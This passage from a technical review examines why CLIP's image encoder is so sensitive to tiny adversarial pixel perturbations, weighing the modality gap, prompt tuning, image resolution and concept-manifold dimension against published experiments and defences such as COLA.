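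The learned prompts improved accuracy for every encoder but hardly changed the perturbation needed. For ViT-B/32, the median rose from 0.0008 to 0.0009, while the supervised ViT-B/32 needed 0.0049. The new prompts closed about 2% of the gap, or at most 5% if rounding hid part of the gain. Some of this gain may come from CLIP-Auto's higher accuracy, because misclassified images lower the median and CLIP-Auto has fewer of them. Wang and colleagues conclude that the image representation matters most and that optimising the prompts has limited impact.

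A search for robust prompts might find better directions than CLIP-Auto, which optimized prompts for accuracy on unperturbed images. But for ViT-B/32 to withstand an attack at 1/255, the typical image would have to be roughly five times as far from its nearest boundary, if the encoder responds linearly. CLIP-Auto increased the perturbation needed to change the prediction by only about an eighth.

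The number of classes doesn't explain the difference from supervised classifiers either. In RoZ's ImageNet tests, both kinds of model classified images into the same 1,000 classes. Having fewer classes also didn't always make CLIP more robust. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the median perturbation for ViT-B/32 was 2.5 times as large as on ImageNet, but for ResNet50 it was the same (although the images differed too).

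The direction of the boundaries more plausibly explains the difference. The supervised models were trained on the tested classes, so their encoders could learn to place images of different classes far apart along the directions that separate them. CLIP's image encoder may never have had to separate those classes by much.

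## Does the gap between image and text embeddings cause the fragility?

The gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings probably doesn't cause its fragility. If we close the gap by shifting all the text embeddings together towards the image embeddings, CLIP gives every image the same label as before, whether or not the image has been attacked. A smaller gap does protect CLIP against other disturbances, such as noise in the text embeddings, which is one reason researchers have linked the gap to robustness. Retraining CLIP to close the gap could also affect image attacks, but it would change the image encoder too.

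### Two separate regions

CLIP's training raises the similarity between an image and its caption, but their embeddings stay far apart. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, put the cosine similarity of a well-matched pair at about 0.3, which is an angle of about 73 degrees. Liang and colleagues described this separation between image and text embeddings in 2022 and named it the modality gap, where a modality is a kind of data, such as images or text.

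The usual measure of the gap is the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding:

gap = ‖ (1/n) Σᵢ zᵢ − (1/n) Σᵢ tᵢ ‖

The gap seems a plausible cause of the fragility because it leaves each image far from every prompt and at nearly the same distance from all of them. If an image has a similarity of 0.26 to the right prompt and 0.24 to a wrong one, the distances are 1.217 and 1.233. A tiny movement would seem enough to bring the image closer to the wrong prompt than to the right one.

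However, the gap can't explain why image classifiers in general are fragile. Supervised classifiers have no text encoder and therefore no modality gap, yet tiny perturbations fool them too. Tiny perturbations also fool LLaVA, which doesn't compare images with CLIP's text embeddings. At most, the gap could explain why CLIP is more fragile than ordinary classifiers.

### Where the gap comes from

Liang and colleagues traced the gap to the state of the encoders before training. An encoder with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and two encoders produce two different cones. As *ViCLIP-OT* (2026) summarises their work, contrastive training then encourages the gap instead of removing it. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) also shows separate clusters before and after training, but attributes the gap mainly to the contrastive loss.

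The evidence conflicts on whether initialisation explains the gap between image and text embeddings. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which moving the two groups of embeddings towards each other raised the loss. This suggests that, at low temperatures, the gap is a local minimum that training can't easily leave. But in other experiments the paper describes, neither initialisation nor differences between the image and text data explained the gap.

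Schrodi and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the gap comes from an information imbalance. A photograph contains much more detail than its caption, so one caption can fit many photographs. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues dispute this in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026), using a toy example of two images that share a caption. They argue that the loss is lowest only when all three embeddings coincide, so imbalance alone shouldn't create a gap.

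This argument seems to get the gradient wrong, counting a repulsive term once when it appears twice in the loss. With both terms included, nothing pulls the images towards the caption once they are equally far from it. The loss depends only on the difference between the two images' distances from the caption, so it is just as low when both distances are 1 as when both are 0. The example therefore doesn't rule out information imbalance as a cause.

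Chowers and colleagues have better evidence against a different explanation for the gap, dimensional collapse, in which each modality's embeddings vary along only a few directions. In their simulations, a gap survived training even when the initial embeddings varied equally in all directions, so collapse isn't necessary for a gap. It isn't sufficient either, because training closed the gap completely in another simulation where each modality initially varied along a single direction.

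### How training can preserve the gap

Chowers and colleagues' own explanation combines initialisation with the effect of the contrastive loss. The loss pulls each text embedding towards its own image embedding and pushes it away from all the image embeddings, by amounts that depend on the softmax probabilities.

Write Sᵢ for the total probability that text i receives when every image in the batch chooses among the texts. The average of Sᵢ over all texts is 1. Suppose that all the images have the same coordinate, a, along some direction, and text i has the coordinate b. Training then moves the text along this direction at a rate proportional to

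(a − b)(1 − Sᵢ) / 2

If Sᵢ is below 1, the text moves towards the images. If Sᵢ is above 1, it moves away from them.

Early in training, the model assigns too much probability to the text embeddings nearest the images, so training moves those away from the images and moves the farthest ones closer. The text embeddings end up sharing about the same coordinate along the gap, and the image embeddings end up sharing a different one. Chowers and colleagues prove that the gradient has this effect when each cluster is tight compared with the distance between the two.

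Later in training, the model matches each image with its own caption, and Sᵢ approaches 1 for every text. The rate above then falls to zero, so training does not narrow the gap, however wide it is, but continues to match images with captions in all other directions. If Sᵢ stays at 1, every image ends up differing from its caption by the same vector, which is at right angles to the differences within each modality. The loss can still be close to zero, because it only requires each caption to be nearer to its own image than the other captions are.

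Measurements support parts of this account. Chowers and colleagues randomly initialised CLIP's ViT-B/32 model 50 times and passed 5,000 images and texts through it. The image and text embeddings formed two clusters that were much farther apart than they were wide, as the theory requires. In trained CLIP and SigLIP models, the gap was also nearly at right angles to the differences among embeddings within each modality.

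Whether a gap survives also depends on temperature. In the simulations, a gap could survive at τ = 0.1 but closed at τ = 1. These simulations use squared distances instead of cosines, so the values correspond to 0.05 and 0.5 on CLIP's scale. CLIP's temperature started at 0.07 and could fall to 0.01, so CLIP trained in or near the range where gaps survive. But the simulations moved each embedding freely, whereas all of CLIP's embeddings depend on shared weights. The theorems therefore describe a plausible mechanism for CLIP's gap but don't prove that it arose this way.

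### Why a smaller gap helps against noise in the text

Chowers and colleagues define robustness as the probability that an image's nearest text stays the same when random noise is added to the text embeddings and the image is left unchanged.

With two prompts, the noise tilts the boundary between them. This barely moves the boundary near the midpoint between the prompts but moves it a lot at points far from there. An image far from the prompts is therefore more likely to end up on the wrong side.

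Let c be the midpoint, and suppose the noise changes each coordinate of the difference between the prompts by a typical amount s. The image's lead then changes by a typical amount of

s ‖z − c‖

Moving the image and prompt embeddings closer together, at right angles to the difference between the prompts, shortens ‖z − c‖ but leaves the lead unchanged. If a hypothetical image has a lead of 0.02, s is 0.03, and the image is 1.2 from the midpoint, normally distributed noise changes its label about 29% of the time. At a distance of 0.6, this falls to 13%.

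Chowers and colleagues turn this result into a simple post-processing step:

1. Calculate the gap vector between the average image embedding and the average text embedding.
2. Remove the parts of this vector that lie along directions in which the texts differ from one another.
3. Move all the text embeddings towards the images by what remains.

The step requires no retraining. The texts all have the same coordinate along the remaining vector, so the shift can't favour one class over another.

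Sometimes the second step removes most of the gap vector. For example, ImageNet's 1,000 prompts can vary in all 512 directions of ViT-B/32's embedding space, leaving no direction exactly at right angles to their differences. Chowers and colleagues therefore offer an approximate version that ignores directions in which the prompts vary only slightly. At their 5% variance threshold, it reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point and could raise robustness to noise by about ten points.

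### What did the experiments perturb?

The main experiments added Gaussian noise to the text embeddings, with 100 random samples for each setting. As the gap narrowed, the noise changed the nearest text less often in both zero-shot classification and multiple-choice questions about images. Accuracy without noise stayed the same. The supplement to *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* reports similar results on CIFAR-10 for three other kinds of random noise.

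A second set of experiments compressed both text and image embeddings by rounding their coordinates to a limited number of values (quantisation). This changes the image embeddings only after the encoder has produced them. The rounding isn't designed to cause wrong answers, and the size of its errors doesn't depend on how strongly the encoder responds to pixels.

Chowers and colleagues also tested rephrasing, because changing the caption template can reduce a model's accuracy by more than 6%. On A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, they replaced the correct answer with another acceptable one and drew new wrong answers from the rest of the dataset. Closing the gap increased accuracy on these altered questions. However, they note that rephrasing violates their assumptions because it shifts the text embeddings in a correlated way, mostly along directions in which texts already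 differ.

Neither the paper nor its supplement includes an attack on pixels. The "robustness perspective" in the title therefore refers to robustness against noise in the embeddings and changes to the text. We need a separate argument to find out how closing the gap affects image attacks.

### Why the same shift can't stop an image attack

Chowers and colleagues' Theorem 3.5 provides that argument. They use the theorem to show that closing the gap preserves accuracy on ordinary images, but it holds for any image embedding, including one that an attacker has moved. The following is an inference from the theorem, not a result they report.

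Let z′ be the embedding of an attacked image, and move every text embedding tᵢ by αv. The squared distance from the image to text i becomes

‖z′ − (tᵢ + αv)‖² = ‖z′ − tᵢ‖² − 2α z′·v + 2α tᵢ·v + α²‖v‖²

The second and last terms don't involve the text. The third is the same for every text because the post-processing uses a v for which all tᵢ·v are equal. All the squared distances therefore change by the same amount, so the nearest text doesn't change.

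The table shows this for a made-up picture of a dog. The shift reduces both squared distances by 0.90 for the clean image and by 0.86 for the attacked one.

| Image | Dog, before shift | Cat, before shift | Dog, after shift | Cat, after shift | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.48 | 1.52 | 0.58 | 0.62 | dog |
| Attacked | 1.51 | 1.49 | 0.65 | 0.63 | cat |

After the shift, the differences look larger relative to the distances, but the attacker has to overcome the same difference. The distance from an image to the boundary, m / ‖t_y − t_j‖, depends only on the image's lead, m, and the difference between the two prompt embeddings, t_y − t_j, neither of which includes the gap.

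The shift also doesn't make the attack harder to compute. It changes all of an image's dot-product scores by the same amount, just as subtracting a shared vector from every prompt does, so PGD would follow the same gradient and find the same perturbation. With fixed prompts, closing the gap this way therefore can't improve robust accuracy.

This is consistent with the results on noisy text. Noise in the prompts tilts the boundary, and a tilt matters more for images farther from the prompts. An image attack leaves the boundary where it is and moves the image embedding by some vector d, which changes the lead by d·(t_y − t_j) regardless of that distance.

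### When closing the gap does change labels

The argument covers shifting the text embeddings without rescaling them to length 1. Rescaling doesn't change the texts' ranking if all tᵢ·v are exactly equal, because the shifted embeddings then have the same length. In practice, these values may differ slightly. The lengths then differ too, and dividing by them, as cosine similarity does, can change which text scores highest.

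Even without rescaling, if the model chooses the nearest text by distance, unequal values of tᵢ·v add a different constant to each class's squared distance through the third term in the formula. These constants are the same for clean and attacked images, so they work like the bias terms in an ordinary classifier. They move each boundary closer to some images and farther from others, but they don't make the image encoder less sensitive.

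Such effects may explain why closing the gap can lower accuracy. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) applied a linear correction to CLIP and tested it on ten zero-shot classification datasets. Strengthening the correction steadily shrank the gap but eventually lowered accuracy. The paper attributes this drop to changes in the margins between classes and in how often the model predicts each class. But learned corrections reduced the gap while maintaining or improving accuracy.

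The size of the gap is also a poor predictor of a model's accuracy. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) found that the gap generally shrank as either encoder grew, but zero-shot performance didn't follow the same pattern. *ViCLIP-OT* describes an earlier study in which image classification performance was related to how evenly the embeddings spread over the sphere, but not strongly related to the gap. Both results are for unperturbed images, but they show why we would learn little about the cause of models' fragility by comparing models with different gaps.

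The theorem doesn't cover retraining. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* closes the gap with a new training loss that spreads both modalities over the whole sphere. A model trained this way has a different image encoder, so its local sensitivity and its margins may both differ from CLIP's. If it were more robust, we couldn't conclude that the smaller gap was the reason. We could test whether it was by moving the retrained model's text embeddings away from its image embeddings again, along a direction in which the prompts don't differ. By the argument above, its robust accuracy should stay the same.

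### Single images that match many captions

The best evidence that the gap matters for image attacks comes from Freiberger and colleagues. They created fooling images, called CLIPMasterPrints, that match many captions better than real pictures do. They made each one by searching for an image that maximized its lowest similarity to any of the chosen captions.

They used three methods. One started from a random image and followed gradients without limiting the size of the change. Another controlled an image generator with an evolutionary search, which doesn't need access to the model's weights. The third was PGD, which started from an ordinary picture and could change each pixel value by up to 15 grey levels.

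In a test with ten famous artworks, the CLIP similarity between each real work and its own title ranged from 0.27 to 0.33. One image made with the unrestricted gradient method scored 0.54 or 0.55 on all ten titles, and the PGD image scored 0.45 to 0.49.

Freiberger and colleagues then targeted 25 ImageNet classes and counted how many real validation images in those classes scored lower than the fooling image. To reduce the gap, they moved the image and text embeddings towards each other, each by a quarter of the gap vector. The table shows the count as a percentage for each fooling image.

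| Method | Original CLIP | Smaller gap, same fooling image | Smaller gap, new fooling image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted gradients | 99.92% | 3.20% | 63.20% |
| Evolutionary search | 97.92% | 1.28% | 38.64% |
| PGD, 15 grey levels | 99.76% | 1.92% | 44.64% |

The original fooling images barely worked on the shifted model. New ones made for it did much better, but the share of real images they outscored was still 37 to 59 percentage points below what the originals had achieved before the shift. Freiberger and colleagues conclude that vulnerability to these images is closely related to the gap.

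That conclusion is reasonable for this attack, but the attack has a different aim from those that change CLIP's label. It targets the ranking of images for a fixed text, as in image search, whereas zero-shot classification ranks texts for a fixed image. The shift-invariance argument doesn't apply here because the term −2α z′·v differs between images and can change their order.

The gap may even give this attack its main advantage. If an attacker moves an image embedding towards the text region, its similarity to every caption can rise by about the same amount. This helps the image beat real images on many captions at once, but it doesn't help one class overtake another. The nearly identical scores on all ten titles fit this explanation. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) likewise concludes that the effect of changing the gap depends on the readout, the rule that turns embeddings into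 an answer.

The perturbations are also much larger. Freiberger and colleagues report that PGD gave poor results when limited to 10 grey levels or less, while one grey level is enough to change CLIP's label on almost every ImageNet photograph. PGD turned the image's embedding about 73 degrees away from the original (a cosine similarity of 0.29). Changing a label can take a far smaller movement, because the embedding only has to cross a class boundary.

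### Projecting images onto the space of texts

In *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) blame CLIP's fragility on misalignment between images and texts and propose a defence called COLA. COLA requires no training but changes several parts of the classification procedure at once.

COLA uses 50 text descriptions for each class, most of them written by a language model, and finds the 256 main directions along which their embeddings lie. It also makes four altered copies of the image by cropping, flipping or resizing it. COLA projects the embeddings of the original and the copies onto the 256 directions, which removes any component that lies outside them. It then compares the five image embeddings with each class's 50 descriptions using optimal transport, a method that matches two weighted sets of points so that the total weighted distance between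 them is as small as possible. COLA predicts the class with the smallest total distance.

The reported gains are large. The table gives accuracy under ten steps of PGD at 1/255 for CLIP's ViT-B/32.

| Dataset | CLIP | COLA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.1% | 50.0% |
| Oxford Pets | 1.0% | 77.2% |
| Caltech101 | 14.7% | 75.3% |
| Average of nine datasets, without ImageNet | 2.4% | 46.2% |

Accuracy on clean ImageNet images rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Under AutoAttack on ImageNet, COLA reached 29.6%, compared with 0.2% for CLIP alone, apparently using the ViT-B/16 model.

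The projection, which brings image embeddings closer to the texts, accounts for less than half of this gain. When Zhu and colleagues ran COLA with and without it, the projection added at most a little over three percentage points under PGD on ImageNet and its variants. Optimal transport doesn't close the gap, since it only calculates a matching cost without moving the embeddings.

The altered copies of the image probably contribute much more. Zhu and colleagues' comparison includes test-time transformation ensembling, an earlier defence that combines CLIP's predictions for several transformed copies. It raised robust accuracy to 50.3% on Oxford Pets and 67.6% on Caltech101 without any projection. Cropping, flipping and rotation move the attacker's pattern to different pixels, which can weaken an attack without changing the gap.

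Zhu and colleagues' own proof also suggests that projection can do little by itself. If the text embeddings lie entirely within the chosen directions, then

Π(z′)·tᵢ = z′·tᵢ

where Π(z′) is the projected image embedding. Projection removes only components that contribute nothing to any text's score. It shortens the image embedding, so the cosine similarities to all texts rise by the same factor, ‖z′‖ / ‖Π(z′)‖. Their order stays the same, and a single misclassified image remains misclassified.

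The proof that projection increases the margin assumes that the right class is already ahead. After a successful attack, the wrong class is ahead, and multiplying all the similarities by the same factor increases its lead. Zhu and colleagues found that projection restores attacked images' similarity to their texts, but for the same reason, this doesn't show that it restores their labels. In practice, 256 directions may not contain every text completely, and the five versions of an image have different scaling factors. These departures from the proof may explain the few points that projection adds.

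COLA may also be less robust than reported. Zhu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows CLIP's weights and gradients, but they describe no attack designed against the altered copies, the projection and the matching step together, and they leave such adaptive attacks to future research. An attacker who optimised one perturbation to work across many random crops and flips might remove much of the gain.

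## Does the number of pixels explain it?

The number of pixels probably contributes to the fragility that CLIP shares with other image classifiers, because an attacker can combine tiny changes to many pixels into one large effect. But it can't explain why CLIP is more fragile than a supervised classifier that takes images of the same size. A 2026 study instead attributes fragility to the dimension of the set of images a network assigns to a concept, and reports very large values for CLIP. However, those values are close to what random noise would give, and the study's samples started as random noise.

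### How tiny changes add up

The simplest argument for why the number of pixels matters comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Take a single artificial neuron that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Its gradient entries are simply its weights, so an attacker who may change every value by ε can move the output by

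ε‖w‖₁ = εmn

where w is the list of weights, n is the number of pixel values and m is the average absolute weight.

How fast this grows with n depends on the weights. Networks usually start training with random weights of typical size 1/√n, which keeps a neuron's output about the same size for any number of inputs. The table shows a made-up neuron whose input is a uniformly mid-grey image. Each weight is +1/√n or −1/√n, with the sign chosen at random.

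| Image | Pixel values | Size of each weight | Typical output | Largest change at ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 0.018 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 0.0026 | 0.5 | 1.52 |

The larger image has 49 times as many values, and the attacker's effect is √49, or 7, times as large. The same invisible change moves the output by less than half its typical size for the small image and by three times its typical size for the large one. Goodfellow and colleagues predicted growth in proportion to n, which would be a factor of 49 here. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that this prediction leaves out the fact that the weights get smaller.

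### Does the image's own signal add up too?

Tanay and Griffin (2016) object in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that the attacker's effect matters only relative to the neuron's ordinary output, which may also grow with n. The ratio of the two depends on the pattern of the weights but not on their overall size. If the weights have random signs, the image's own contributions mostly cancel while the attacker's add up, so the ratio grows with √n. If the weights instead follow a pattern that distinguishes the classes, the image's contributions add up too, and the ratio can stay constant.

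Tanay and Griffin trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, once at 28 × 28 pixels and once at 200 × 200. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Causing 99% of the test digits to be misclassified took perturbations with a Euclidean length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. That is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, or 40 grey levels, so having 51 times as many pixels hardly helped the attacker.

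Neural networks behave differently. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 to as much as 256 × 256 by copying pixels, and trained a separate convolutional network at each size. The networks had the same number of parameters and were equally accurate on unperturbed images. But the sum of the absolute gradient entries, which determines the attacker's first-order effect, grew with √n, which is eight times larger at the largest size than at the smallest. Vulnerability grew with that sum.

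Copied pixels contain no new information, so the added fragility must come from the networks and their training. One likely reason is that training never penalises a network for responding to differences among the 64 copies of a pixel, because the copies are identical in every training image. An attacker can create such differences. This fits Tanay and Griffin's explanation of adversarial examples, which is that a class boundary can tilt along directions in which the training images hardly vary, bringing it close to the images without lowering accuracy. They found that stronger regularisation, which discourages overfitting, reduces the tilt.

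Adversarial training also weakened the effect of image size in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' networks and eventually removed it, although accuracy on unperturbed images began to fall at about that point. So even ordinary convolutional networks don't have to be fragile just because their images have many pixels.

### How far the theory reaches

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' theorem extends the single-neuron argument to whole networks, but only under strict assumptions. The weights must be random, uncorrelated and centred on zero, with a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs. Each neuron must pass on only positive values and block half of its inputs, independently of the weights. The result on per-pixel attacks also requires all pixels to have equivalent paths to the output.

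Trained weights don't meet these conditions. The theorem also excludes residual connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer. Both kinds of CLIP image encoder contain them. Replacing some layers with average pooling, which averages neighbouring values, dampens the gradients because the pooling weights are fixed and equal. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) removes some other restrictions, such as limits on a network's width, but its networks also have random weights.

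The linear argument also assumes that a network responds almost linearly to small changes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on networks made of many linear pieces and found that the path from an image to its adversarial example crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction. The response is therefore not strictly linear, but it can still rise steadily from piece to piece, which may be why first-order predictions matched Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' measurements so well.

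### Could the data make fragility unavoidable?

Other researchers have looked for the cause in high-dimensional geometry. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. One network made no errors on 20 million random test points. But an attack that stayed on the inner sphere found points the network misclassified at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. For comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

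They proved that if any classifier gets a share p of the inner sphere right, the average distance to its nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With 1% errors, this is 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.006 in 150,528. In high dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to any given equator, so even errors packed into a single cap reach close to most points.

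The bound doesn't apply if the classifier makes no errors. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network, well suited to the task, on unlimited data, and it separated the spheres perfectly. When they trained the same network on a million points, it had adversarial examples. The bound also requires data spread evenly over a sphere, and photographs aren't distributed that way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the bound probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

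*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses a related theorem about the distribution of added random noise, so it doesn't depend on how photographs are distributed. Suppose we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 4 grey levels to a 224 × 224 image, and a classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong. The theorem then implies that at least half of the copies lie within a Euclidean distance of 0.037 of an image that the classifier gets wrong. The noise has a length of about 6.1, which is 167 times that distance, and this ratio grows with √n. High dimension can therefore explain why a classifier that usually withstands random noise, as CLIP does, fails under a much smaller attack. But the theorem concerns Euclidean distance from the noisy copies, so we can't infer from it how large a per-pixel change the original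 image can withstand.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, studied images as points in a cube, with one dimension per pixel value. They proved that, for any class to which a classifier assigns at most half the cube, a random image is misclassified or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance ε with a probability of at least

1 − U exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

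U is the class's highest density anywhere in the cube, on a scale where an even spread has a density of 1. If U is 1, nearly every image is vulnerable at a distance of 1.5, the longest perturbation that a budget of 1/255 allows at CLIP's usual image size.

Real images are much more concentrated. If a class filled only half the range of each of the 150,528 pixel values, U would be 2 to the power of 150,528. The formula would then guarantee nothing until ε reached about 129, an average change of 85 grey levels per value. For attacks that limit the change to each pixel value, it guarantees nothing at a limit of 1/255, even if U is 1. Shafahi and colleagues show that the bound can't be made much stronger in general, because some sets in the cube nearly match it.

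Shafahi and colleagues also proved that more pixels don't necessarily lower the best achievable robustness. If we replace every pixel of a handwritten digit with a b × b block of copies, the Euclidean perturbation that defeats every possible classifier becomes b times as long, so the change per pixel stays the same. Ordinary training still produced more fragile classifiers on the enlarged digits, as it did for Simon-Gabriel and colleagues. CIFAR-10 classifiers were also far more vulnerable than classifiers of digits enlarged to 56 × 56, although the images have almost the same number of values (3,072 and 3,136). Shafahi and colleagues attribute this difference to the greater complexity of CIFAR-10's images.

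### Changing the resolution

Fort tested the effect of resolution by varying only which values the attacker could change. The network, the large ViT fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, takes images of 384 × 384 pixels. In one attack, Fort enlarged each 32 × 32 picture and then perturbed all 442,368 values. In the other, he perturbed the 3,072 original values and then enlarged the picture.

The table gives the AUROC of two distance-based scores for separating CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images perturbed at 1/255. Before the attacks, all the values were about 97% or 98%. The middle row comes from another experiment in the same paper, which used a version of the architecture that takes smaller images.

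| Where the attacker changes pixels | Mahalanobis distance | Relative Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32, before enlarging to 384 × 384 | 93.11% | 90.13% |
| 224 × 224 | 56.14% | 69.82% |
| 384 × 384 | 41.33% | 71.84% |

Restricting the attacker to 3,072 values prevented most of the damage, even though the network was the same as in the bottom row. After enlargement, the restricted perturbation can still change the whole picture by up to about one grey level. The attacker mainly loses the ability to draw fine patterns, so the network must be especially sensitive to those. Going from 224 to 384 pixels made the attack stronger against one score but not the other. These tests are small, and the comparison of the top and bottom rows used only 32 images. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) also distinguishes the number of pixel values from the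 number of independent directions the attacker can use.

Fort attacked CLIP too, but didn't vary its resolution. Wang and colleagues' RoZ results allow a rough comparison, because CLIP's larger ResNets take larger images: the standard input is 224 pixels wide for ResNet50, 288 for ResNet50x4 and 384 for ResNet50x16. The smallest successful perturbation grew with input size, with DeepFool's median rising from 0.0002 to 0.0003 and 0.0005. If pixel count were the main influence, it should have shrunk by a factor of about 1.7 from the first model to the last. The larger models are also wider, deeper and more accurate, so extra pixels may still make them easier to attack, but other differences clearly outweighed that effect.

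A cleaner test could compare the two versions of CLIP's ViT-L/14 that OpenAI released, one at 224 pixels and one with additional training at 336 pixels. Fort's method would be even cleaner because it leaves the encoder unchanged. Researchers could perturb small pictures before and after enlarging them for CLIP. They could then repeat both attacks on a supervised network to see whether fine patterns matter more for CLIP.

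The number of pixels alone can't explain why CLIP is more fragile than the supervised models in RoZ and the adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP, because all of them receive the same number of pixel values. It can contribute to these differences only through what each encoder has learned to do with the pixels.

### The dimension of a concept

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) argues that researchers have been studying the wrong dimension. It defines a network's perceptual manifold for a concept as the set of all images that the network assigns to that concept with at least a certain confidence. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers must give the concept a probability above 0.9, while CLIP must give the image a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 to a prompt such as "a photo of a bedroom". Natural images typically reach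 only about 0.3 with such prompts, and white noise about 0.25.

To sample this set, they start from an image with independent random pixel values. They change the image step by step to raise its score, much as PGD does but without a perturbation budget, and stop when the score reaches the threshold. They repeat this with new noise to collect up to a million samples, then estimate the samples' dimension in two ways.

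The participation ratio describes how evenly the samples vary in different directions. If λⱼ is the variance along the jth principal direction, the ratio is

(Σⱼ λⱼ)² / Σⱼ λⱼ²

It equals 20 if the samples vary equally along 20 directions and not at all along the others.

The two-nearest-neighbour method (2NN) estimates dimension by comparing each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the second distance is more than μ times the first with probability μ⁻ᵈ. The second neighbour is therefore more than twice as far away for a quarter of samples on a flat surface, but for only about one in a million in 20 dimensions. The method needs exponentially more samples as the dimension rises, so Salvatore and colleagues treat its high estimates as lower bounds.

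| Network and input | Participation ratio, network | Participation ratio, natural images | 2NN, network | 2NN, natural images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier, 32 × 32 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| CLIP, 32 × 32 (enlarged for the encoder) | about 2,650 | 10–11 | at least 412 | 21–23 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, 224 × 224 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |

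CLIP's full-size images have 150,528 dimensions, and its samples vary in almost all of them. Using a meaningless string of letters as the prompt gave practically the same result. All the full-size CLIP samples look like noise to a person. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the manifold of almost any concept fills so much of the space of possible images that every image lies close to it. This would explain why a small perturbation can move an image into a wrong class.

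### Do the samples inherit their dimension from the noise?

The starting images already vary independently in every direction. If gradient ascent changes them only a little, their dimension will stay high whatever the shape of the manifold. To judge how much this matters, we need the same estimates for the starting noise, which Salvatore and colleagues don't report.

For N images of pure noise with n pixel values, the participation ratio should be about n / (1 + n/N). With a million images, this gives 3,063 at 32 × 32 and about 131,000 at 224 × 224. If we treat the distances between noise images as normally distributed, the 2NN estimates are roughly 480 and 3,500. The figures for the CIFAR-10 classifier and for CLIP at full size are close to what we would get from noise without any network. CLIP's participation ratio is slightly higher than the noise value, perhaps because of a different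 number of samples or a correction to the estimate. The result for the meaningless prompt is also what we would expect if the noise determined the dimension.

Sampling from other starting points would test this. Suppose the researchers started from photographs with a participation ratio of 20 and pixel values with a standard deviation of 0.25. Even if gradient ascent added independent changes of 15 grey levels to every value, the ratio would rise only to about 22. The same manifold could appear to have about 20 dimensions or over 130,000, depending on where the search began. Salvatore and colleagues started from natural images in one experiment, but they report only how far the images had to move. Another useful control would be a random walk inside the manifold after reaching the threshold, because it would gradually remove the starting point's influence.

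The comparison with people has a similar problem. A person would still call a photograph a cat after slight changes to any or all of its pixels, so the set of all images that a person would call a cat also has the full 150,528 dimensions. The figure of about 20 describes a collection of photographs, not that larger set. The sets for people and networks can still differ in how far they extend in each direction.

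The CLIP experiment shows that gradient ascent can raise the similarity of random noise to a prompt from about 0.25 to 0.6, twice the level of a matching photograph, while the image still looks like noise. CLIP's encoder must therefore be highly sensitive around noise images too. The experiment does not measure how far an attack moves the embeddings of photographs.

### Is dimension or size responsible?

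Salvatore and colleagues support their explanation with a simple model in which the manifold is an ellipsoid with a random centre. If the space has D dimensions and the ellipsoid d, the expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid. Two random points differ by an average squared distance of 1/6 in each dimension. The first term counts the dimensions in which the ellipsoid has no width and can't come any closer to the image. The second is the remaining distance in the other dimensions, where the ellipsoid reaches out by R.

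For CIFAR-10 images, with radii chosen to match the manifold's estimated volume, the squared distance falls from about 500 for an ellipsoid with few dimensions to about 50 for one with all 3,072. But high dimension brings the manifold close only if the manifold is also large. The radii here range from 6 to 30. If the radius R were 1, the squared distance would still be about 467 for an ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions.

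Even the large ellipsoid is too far away to explain adversarial examples. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, but changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 moves an image of this size a Euclidean distance of at most 1.7. The model describes a trend but doesn't predict that such small attacks will succeed.

### The 18 networks

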